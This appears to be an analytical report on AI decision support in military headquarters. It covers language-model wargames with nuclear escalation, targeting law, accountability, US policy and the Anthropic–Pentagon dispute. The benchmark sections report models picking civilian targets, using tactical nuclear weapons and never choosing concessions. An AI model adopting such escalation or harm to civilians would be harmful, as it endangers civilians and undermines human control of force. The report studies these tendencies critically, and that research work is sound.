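Drinkall's benchmark of legal and moral risk examined which targets models attacked in 90 simulated crises across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all selected civilian targets in some of the simulations. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, almost four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The rise may reflect a growing tolerance for harm, as Drinkall argues, or the wars may simply have become more violent by then.

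### Payne's nuclear games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed simulation so far in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

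On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

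| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Most extreme action it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Nuclear threat against major cities |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Final nuclear warning |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | All-out nuclear war |

The wins leave out the games that models played against themselves. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of games, which means 20 of the 21. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, a game that ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. (Confusingly, King’s College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for nuclear threats.)

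A nuclear strike rate sounds worse per game than per decision, because an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 10 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. The 10 per cent rate is roughly consistent with a critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, which reports that no model chose tactical strikes or anything more severe in over 11 per cent of its actions. Ten per cent is still an alarming rate for nuclear strikes, but a model with that rate would choose something else in most of its decisions.

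### How the rules and the wording pushed upwards

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead ended the game. A threat against the enemy's cities counted for much less until either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one to make their threats count for more. The game hid the numbers behind the actions from the models but showed them the changes in territory.

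The game also included accidents, which could only make an action more severe. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving up one to three steps. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the action it had chosen. The forum post objects that Payne still cites those two games as evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to go that far. The objection is fair, although Payne also states more than once that accidents caused both outcomes.

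The scenario texts also discouraged concessions. Players read in one that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and in another that backing down would cause allies to defect. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight actions that conceded something. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. Much of this may be obedience to a text that described concessions as disastrous. That explanation would hardly reassure a headquarters, because a real commander's instructions in a crisis might well describe them the same way.

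GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Its typical highest level of escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening cities and a final warning. Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave the model a preference for restraint that enough pressure can override. (Panda and Reddie describe him as blaming that training for escalation, which is nearly the opposite.) But only certain scenarios had deadlines, including an expected first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government. As Payne acknowledges, the effect of the deadline therefore can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

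### What happened between opposing models

Payne's games are also the best available evidence on how opposing systems react to each other. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, and after 18 per cent of those that were actual nuclear strikes or something more severe. Opponents mostly answered threats with counter-threats, as in the example of the alerted aircraft.

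The models also made wrong predictions based on each other's past behaviour. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. On the final turn, Gemini predicted another conventional attack, partly because of this record. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Software that estimates a real enemy's intentions from past behaviour has the same weakness, because its forecasts are least reliable when the enemy has a new reason to act differently.

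Using the same model on both sides did not reliably prevent escalation. Claude against Claude went nuclear on turn 4 and was over by turn 7, whereas GPT-5.2 against itself never came close to going nuclear. Each pairing was played only once, so this is weak evidence. Payne says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on everything he reports. He has put the code and results online, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the tournament.

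### A larger test with single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest later study, used a different method, asking eight models to recommend an action in scenarios written by experts in international relations. Seventy-six of the 151 scenarios were about nuclear escalation. In these, the model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers put every question to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

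The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, from China's Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, also Chinese. Every model recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The study did not collect human answers, so these rates are hard to judge. Two of the five options were nuclear, so picking at random would have given 40 per cent.

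Answers often changed when a question was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. An officer who wants support for a nuclear threat could therefore sometimes get it by asking again. Consistency did not guarantee restraint either. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and recommended no escalation most often, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

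The share of answers that were nuclear options depended more on which state the model advised than on added wording about threats to that state. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real doctrine, since the models often cited the advised state's own policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

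Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games against other models and itself in Payne's. Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. The rest probably comes from the design of Payne's games, which had rules that rewarded escalation, opponents that retaliated and scenarios that ruled out retreat. It makes little sense to call a model hawkish or dovish without describing the task it was given.

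Wording can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes substantially lowered it in an earlier study's war game. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A headquarters could ask for at least one option that includes a concession. But because models are so sensitive to wording, an anxious officer's phrasing could undo the effect without anyone noticing.

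### From the game to the headquarters

The conditions in these studies were very different from those in a real command. Payne's models played national leaders and had to act on every turn, while a staff tool drafts options that people can reject. Jensen and colleagues' questions are closer to advice, but their models had no intelligence reports and could not ask for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. When they did, they usually proposed combining the listed options or attached conditions to one, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. A working system, with its own instructions and documents, might behave better or worse than the model alone.

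Decisions in a war game have no real consequences for the players. Payne suggests that Kennedy and Khrushchev held back in 1962 partly out of intense fear, which a model may lack. The same objection applies to human players, and Panda and Reddie say that data from their games also seem to overstate willingness to use nuclear weapons. A fair test would therefore compare models with people in the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues did. Comparing models with the historical record is less fair, because no leader in a real crisis has acted under the rules of Payne's game.

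Models also change within months. Payne published in February 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-5.2's percentages may be too high or too low for the newer model. There is stronger evidence that answers vary with the model, the wording and even the run, which studies of several designs have found since 2024. Buyers therefore have reason to test the exact version and instructions that the staff will use, and to repeat the test after each update.

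Panda and Reddie rightly make the more basic objection that games between models produce data about models and provide little evidence of how people would handle a nuclear crisis. The missing experiment is a crisis game played by two groups of experienced officers, only one of which has the software. Researchers could compare the number of strikes, the time spent in discussion and the number of peaceful options considered in each group to measure both the harmful and the helpful effects of machine advice.

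### Nuclear weapons and the information that reaches leaders

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues, relying on a fact sheet by the Arms Control Association, list the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, though Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for human control. These are policy statements, and outsiders can't inspect nuclear command systems to check whether governments follow them.

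A government could keep this promise and still let software shape the decision. Suppose it receives 40 intelligence reports on a neighbour's troop movements, 30 describing them as an exercise and ten as preparation for an attack. A language model's summary might open with the ten, because they are more urgent, and mention the rest in half a sentence. The president would still make the decision freely, but would base it on a misleading summary.

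The best-known false alarm of the Cold War also arose before any leader had to decide. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a malfunction to his superiors. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov's job was to assess warnings before they went up the chain of command, and he had no authority to use nuclear weapons. Decision-support software could take over this kind of assessment.

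Some official language covers this earlier work. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. That promise covers more than the launch order, but the word "critical" is open to interpretation. It surely includes a warning of incoming missiles. It is less clear whether it includes a program that sorts the morning's reports, or one that moves a conventional target up a list without data showing that the target belongs to a nuclear force.

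Annett would reserve the closest human control for decisions that commit a state to a course, and let software set the pace of the rest. That is sensible where a staff can tell the two kinds of decision apart in advance. In a crisis, a staff often can't, because the other side decides how seriously to take a move. A headquarters may consider it routine to send a rocket battery to the border, but the other side may see preparation for an attack.

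The United States has long sought confirmation of a missile attack from two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both. A program that merges their signals into a single score can undermine this safeguard, since an officer who sees "98 per cent" can't tell whether both sensors indicate an attack or one strong reading produced the score. To keep the safeguard, the screen would have to show the two readings separately.

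## Law, policy and responsibility

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only what a person has selected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive therefore applies to the division's guided rockets but not to the software that proposes where to aim them.

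The directive's narrow scope was deliberate. When the Pentagon last revised it, in January 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it was about autonomous weapon systems, "which are certainly not synonymous with artificial intelligence", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them. Oddly, a program that finds bridging vehicles counts as part of the weapon if engineers build it into a missile, but not if it runs in Maven and an officer sends the coordinates to a battery. Adding decision support to the directive might not change much by itself, because semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the senior-level review that autonomous ones need.

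The gap is in the rules for testing and approval. The law of war and the military's targeting doctrine both apply whatever software a headquarters uses. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the new text holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war regardless of any automated tool, and warns against over-reliance on AI output. It also discusses future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

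The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by late October. The memorandum does not mention decision support, so the Pentagon could comply fully and still leave decision support out of the directive.

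Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Congress's defence act for 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The bill for 2027 was still unfinished in October, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described a Senate proposal for a command devoted to robotic and autonomous systems. Neither measure settles when a commander may rely on a target recommended by AI.

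### Speed and assurance

Defence Secretary Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI memorandum in January 2026 to create an "AI-first" force. It orders the Pentagon to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It sets up a board that can waive internal requirements unless a statute imposes them, and tells contracting officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning software that doesn't quite do what its users intend.

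The memorandum still allows testing, but anyone who wants more of it must justify it. If a headquarters needs three weeks to test a new model on its own planning tasks, a 30-day deadline leaves nine days to fix any problems it finds. The developer may release another version soon afterwards.

The Pentagon also has very few people to do the checking. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, but the division that teaches its staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The auditors surveyed officials from ten projects. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would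 continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not formal rules.

Trump's June order restores some of the balance, at least on paper. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. It places accountability in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the order's language on constitutional rights "lip service". Whether the order provides real assurance will depend on the test methods and on who has time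 to apply them.

### A building on an old list

Suppose a division's software recommends attacking a building. The database lists it as a barracks, but no analyst has confirmed that for eight years. Before attacking, the commander has three main duties under the law of armed conflict: distinction, proportionality and precaution. Their fullest statement is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of all three duties as binding.

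*Distinction* means attacking only military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Its use as a barracks eight years ago is not enough. Under the Protocol, an attacker in doubt must presume that a building with a normally civilian use, such as a school, is civilian. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption, which applies unless the available information indicates a military objective. An old database entry is a poor basis for overcoming that presumption because it can make a doubtful case look settled.

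The commander has to know who last confirmed the building's use, when, and on what evidence. If 2 per cent of buildings of that type change use each year, an eight-year-old entry has about a 15 per cent chance of being out of date. A score of 0.98 beside the entry doesn't help the commander judge whether it is current if the score only measures how well the building in today's image matches the one in the file.

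Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, and the law sets no required percentage of certainty. The classic precedent is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because his judgement, though wrong, was reasonable given what he knew. The rule protects honest mistakes, but gives much less protection to a commander who could have checked the date of the record and didn't.

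*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help estimate that harm. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a target is about to move and only a larger bomb is available in time. The system shows the larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm, and the commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the risk of letting the target escape.

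The commander still has to know which people the estimate counted. Suppose the building is now a clinic with 60 people inside. If the software takes each building's use from the same database, it counts no civilians in the "barracks" and perhaps two in the house next door. The strike then easily passes the proportionality check, because the check contains the same mistake as the target list. The estimate of military advantage is also wrong, since there are no soldiers to attack, and no calculation will reveal that error either.

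*Precaution* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if they learn that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the time available. A bridging vehicle may drive off in ten minutes, but the division can usually wait for a drone to pass over the building, which will still be there tomorrow.

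Better software should raise this standard. If a program can compare old and new satellite images in a few minutes, a commander can hardly claim that the comparison was not feasible. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomalies. A commander who relies on such checks has to know which ones the software ran and which it skipped. The strike on the school at Minab showed that staff can assume a check exists when nobody has built it.

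The age and origin of the facts matter more here than the model's weights, which a commander does not need to understand. Moving targets are harder because the commander may have to rely on an image model's label, and so has to know how often the model is wrong in similar conditions.

### Who answers for the strike

Suppose the division strikes the building and kills 30 people in the clinic. At least four people or groups contributed to the mistake, and the state they served has its own obligations.

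Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who approved an attack in the sincere belief that the building was a barracks would not have had that intent or knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for a similar crime, so ignoring an obvious warning might be enough for a conviction in some courts. National military law also covers less serious fault, and an American officer can be charged with dereliction of duty for carelessness alone.

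The analyst approved the target without opening a recent image. Whether that was careless depends on the analyst's instructions and workload. An analyst with two minutes per target and no instruction to check the image's date has a fairly good defence.

Months earlier, another officer had configured the software to accept records up to ten years old without a fresh check. With a limit of five years, the building would have gone to somebody for review. The officer never saw the building, but the decision affected every entry on the list. Criminal law deals badly with such decisions because it usually starts from a particular attack and works back to the people who ordered it.

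The *developer* may have broken its contract if it promised a warning about old records and didn't deliver one. Outsiders would find it hard to sue the developer, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1988 that contractors have a defence against claims over a design if they build equipment to reasonably precise government specifications and disclose the dangers they know of. A developer's employee could face criminal charges for knowingly helping in a crime, but supplying software that repeats an old record falls far short of that.

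A state is legally responsible for everything its armed forces do. It owes reparation for a violation even if nobody can identify a guilty individual, so state responsibility has no gap in law. In practice, victims rarely have a court that can order the state to pay.

People disagree about whether there is a gap in individual responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that it would be unjust to blame either the programmer or the commander for what a fully autonomous weapon chooses to do. Decision support leaves the choice to a person, so his argument doesn't apply directly. But Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), see legal and ethical risks wherever people and machines share decisions, even when a person formally makes the final one. Kahn, by contrast, expects armed forces to write rules that assign responsibility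 to commanders and operators of autonomous systems, similar to the rules they already have for when a ship runs aground or an aircraft crashes.

Kahn is probably right about discipline. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, and it was already hard before AI. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for one held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but prosecuted none, because it considered the attack unintentional. Decision-support software can make criminal responsibility even harder to establish by dividing one bad decision among several people who each made a defensible choice.

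Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. That would stop everyone from blaming someone else, but it would be unfair if the designated person can't see the date of the record or change the ten-year limit. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. It would help to also name the officer who sets the threshold, since that officer has the most influence over how many such mistakes get through.

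### What binds states

Most recent international texts on military AI are political promises.

| Text | Who has joined | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | Every state | Yes |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | About 175 states, not the United States | Yes for its parties; many of its rules bind everyone as custom |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by late 2024, including the United States | No |
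| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain, 2024 | 159 votes for; Russia and North Korea against | No |
| Declaration of the military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present, not the United States or China | No |

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and monitors respect for the Geneva Conventions, has argued since 2021 for a new treaty on autonomous weapons. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't predict well enough, and to restrict the rest. It has not proposed a similar ban on decision-support software. It says legal duties rest on people, not software, so the software should inform human judgement without replacing it. Under that position, the division could use its target list, provided an officer had the time and information to question the entry for the building.

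The United States launched the 2023 Political Declaration, which covers military AI in general, not only weapons. Its signatories undertake, among other things, to hold legal reviews, test systems across their intended uses and train personnel. Kahn notes that the declaration refers to automation bias. It provides for no inspections or penalties. Such a declaration can still be useful if armed forces copy it into their own orders, which bind soldiers, but outsiders can't easily tell whether that has happened.

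The A Coruña summit in February 2026 was the third on responsible military AI, after The Hague and Seoul. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the Seoul text in 2024. The A Coruña text covered similar topics, including human responsibility, clear chains of command, testing and training, but only 35 countries endorsed it. It's hard to say how much of the drop reflects doubts about the content and how much reluctance to accept limits that the United States and China had refused.

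United Nations negotiators have focused mostly on autonomous weapons. The expert group in Geneva has a mandate until the end of 2026 and works by consensus, so a single objection can block agreement. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus on the last step of targeting has overshadowed other uses of AI that may matter more. For example, a treaty banning autonomous weapons outright would not have protected the clinic, because a person approved the strike.

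### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies also try to limit military AI. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first developer to put a leading model on classified networks. According to the company's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

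Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in unlawful surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. The two sides' stated intentions were close, but they disagreed about who should have the power to enforce them.

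On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" in early March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

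The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Judge Rita Lin held that openly enforcing the terms of a contract did not meet this definition. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

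On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The second statute covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even with good intentions, because the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's honest and upfront restrictions.

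The judges in Washington said they did not disagree with the California decision, and the rulings are consistent on the wording of the two statutes. They are less consistent on motive, since the Washington majority rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* shows that the request was still pending later that month.

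Both sides have a serious argument. A commander can't plan around a model that may refuse a task during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic. But a developer probably knows better than its customer where its model is unreliable, and Anthropic stated its limits openly. The Pentagon could have bought another model. The need to also bar its contractors from using Claude is much more debatable.

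The June order makes the Pentagon's view general policy. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's principles, subject to waivers of up to a year. They must also ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it, without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement would also help auditors who need to rerun a system to reproduce its earlier advice.

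Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have protected the people in the clinic. A person approved the strike, so it was not autonomous warfare, and the terms Anthropic was defending would have allowed Claude to summarise the building's file.

### Rules for a headquarters

The old database entry is also a good test of the practical rules that officials and researchers have proposed. Certifying users would help if the course taught officers to check a record's date, but not if their screens didn't show it. The certification may also become outdated when the software changes.

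Approval thresholds do more, because they direct attention to the doubtful cases. A list of 1,000 buildings might include 700 confirmed a year ago and 300 confirmed eight years ago. If 2 per cent change use each year, about 14 of the recent entries and 45 of the old ones are out of date. At ten minutes each, checking the 300 old entries takes 50 hours and could find 45 of the 59 errors. Checking the other 700 takes another 117 hours and could find the remaining 14. A headquarters short of staff should start with the old records, and it could then send any building near houses to a more senior officer.

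Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. With six stages and ten minutes per review, a list of 1,000 targets would take 1,000 hours. Such review may be worth the time for a few difficult targets, but for a long list it would probably become a formality.

Records help investigators find the cause of a mistake and look for others like it, although they don't prevent the first one. The Pentagon already requires such records from software developers. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test code must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A person must also approve AI-generated changes to functions that affect safety. The rule does not cover advice to commanders. Extending it to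 target recommendations would be fairly easy, and the record should include the threshold in force at the time and the name of the officer who set it.

Incident reporting is the least developed of these rules. The June order defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, including malfunctions and attacks, but the term does not appear again in the public text. The definition would also fit the clinic case poorly, because the software passed on the record as its developers intended. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. Suppliers can report faults in their software, but they may never learn that a building's use had changed.

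A better rule would require units to report near misses too. If an officer notices that a "barracks" is now a clinic and only deletes that entry, the other old entries stay on the list. If 40 checks find six such errors, the headquarters has a first estimate that 15 per cent of its old records are wrong and a good reason to stop using them unchecked. Officers will report less if each report can end a career. To encourage reporting, American civil aviation regulators spare pilots some penalties when they promptly report an unintentional violation. An armed force could do the same for near misses, but extending that protection to strikes that killed civilians would conflict with its duty to investigate them.

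## What headquarters could look like by 2030

Rules about old records and near misses will have to work while headquarters are changing their software. Some of those changes are backed by a contract, a budget request and a list of units. The rest are forecasts, including almost everything written about smaller staffs and AI agents that run part of an operation.

### Programmes with dates

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the U.S. Army's biggest modernisation project, according to The Washington Times (2026). It replaces separate programs for artillery, supply and airspace with one shared store of data, which everyone from a soldier to a corps commander can use through apps. In July 2026, the U.S. Army announced in *Army leaders* that prototyping was over and that delivery would start with I Corps, the headquarters for Army troops across the Indo-Pacific. Major General Patrick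 Ellis, whose division had just tested the prototype in the Mojave Desert, called it "functional but not optimized". By September, III Armored Corps in Texas was receiving a basic version (Lawrence, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, 2026).

| Programme | Stated aim | Dates and money |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, United States | AI-enabled decisions in every command, now including supply and readiness | Permanent programme planned by September 2026; contract ceiling of $1.3 billion |
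| NGC2, U.S. Army | Shared data at every level up to corps | I Corps by September 2027 if funds allow; 11 divisions and four corps by September 2032 |
| Maven, NATO | One system in which all 32 members can share information | In initial operation since 2026; wider rollout expected but undated |
| Digital Targeting Web, Britain | Connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all services | 2027; more than £1 billion |
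| "Intelligentised" forces, China | Armed forces that use AI throughout | Faster progress by 2027, modernisation largely complete by 2035 |

The Maven contract figure comes from Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), and the NATO entry from Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. Britain announced its targeting web in the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025. China's dates cover its whole armed forces, so an outsider can infer little from them about what any Chinese headquarters will have in 2030.

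The Army has named the next units to receive NGC2 only up to September 2027, the end of fiscal 2027. *Army Modernization* (2026), an August audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls for better schedule and cost information before the Army expands the system. MeriTalk's article on the audit, *GAO*, describes the goal for 2032 as tentative. The Army hopes to equip two to three divisions a year, according to Smith's *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions* (2026). If it keeps that pace from the start of fiscal 2027, between eight and all 11 divisions would have the system by September 2030.

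The money is harder to reconcile with that pace. Army officials told the auditors that the full system costs more than $1 billion for the 4th Infantry Division alone. The Army has requested $904 million for fiscal 2027 to develop and expand NGC2, according to *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026), which would not cover one division at that price. Later divisions may cost less, and other parts of the budget evidently contribute, since the Army identified about $3.3 billion in requests for the year before. But officials said the total could exceed several billion dollars a year. Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, who commands I Corps, said in October that the speed depends on resources, which he does not control. Congress had not yet approved the money.

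Forecasts don't include such lists or prices. In Breaking Defense's *What to expect from military AI in 2030*, experts suggest that the biggest advances may come in supply, intelligence and decision-making rather than in robots. This is plausible and fits current spending, but they don't say which headquarters will work differently or how.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since, and by 2026 the strongest models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure reliably.

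Small differences in that rate matter a lot by 2030. Over four years, doubling every seven months multiplies the length by about 116, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about 4,100. Forecasters also disagree about what such growth would mean. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, said in October 2025 that agents able to work as employees were about a decade away. If he is right, a headquarters in 2030 would still need people to supervise most of what its agents do.

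Neither growth rate is a forecast of progress in campaign planning. A programming task usually comes with all the necessary files and a test that shows whether the program works, so an agent can run the test, fix any faults and try again. A division has no such test for a river crossing before attempting it. Its planners must also work with some false reports and without some facts that nobody has written down, while the enemy tries to defeat the plan.

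Length is also a poor measure of difficulty in command. A commander may need only ten minutes to decide whether to send in the reserve, but that decision can be harder than a week of programming. A 50% success rate is far too low for most staff work. In METR's 2025 paper, the best model completed tasks of about an hour 50% of the time, but it reached 80% only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

AI's progress in programming will still help with staff work that resembles programming, such as querying a database, cleaning up a spreadsheet or rebuilding a convoy schedule. By 2030 a headquarters might have excellent software for scheduling lorries but mediocre software for predicting what the enemy will do. Staff who see the scheduling software work well every day may come to trust the predictions too much.

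### What slows adoption

Armed forces get new models later than everyone else. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that choosing a supplier now takes days instead of months, according to ExecutiveGov. Getting permission to run a system on a military network can still take up to 18 months, by which time a model would be several releases old. The Pentagon is reviewing that procedure. Platforms that already have permission can probably add new models much faster, which may be how the Pentagon intends to meet its 30-day deadline.

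Secret data also needs secure computers. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the Pentagon official James Mazol said the number of Maven users had doubled since January and called computing power one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. The Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. It wants government-owned centres and computers in containers near the front. In September it was still seeking money from Congress for the centres.

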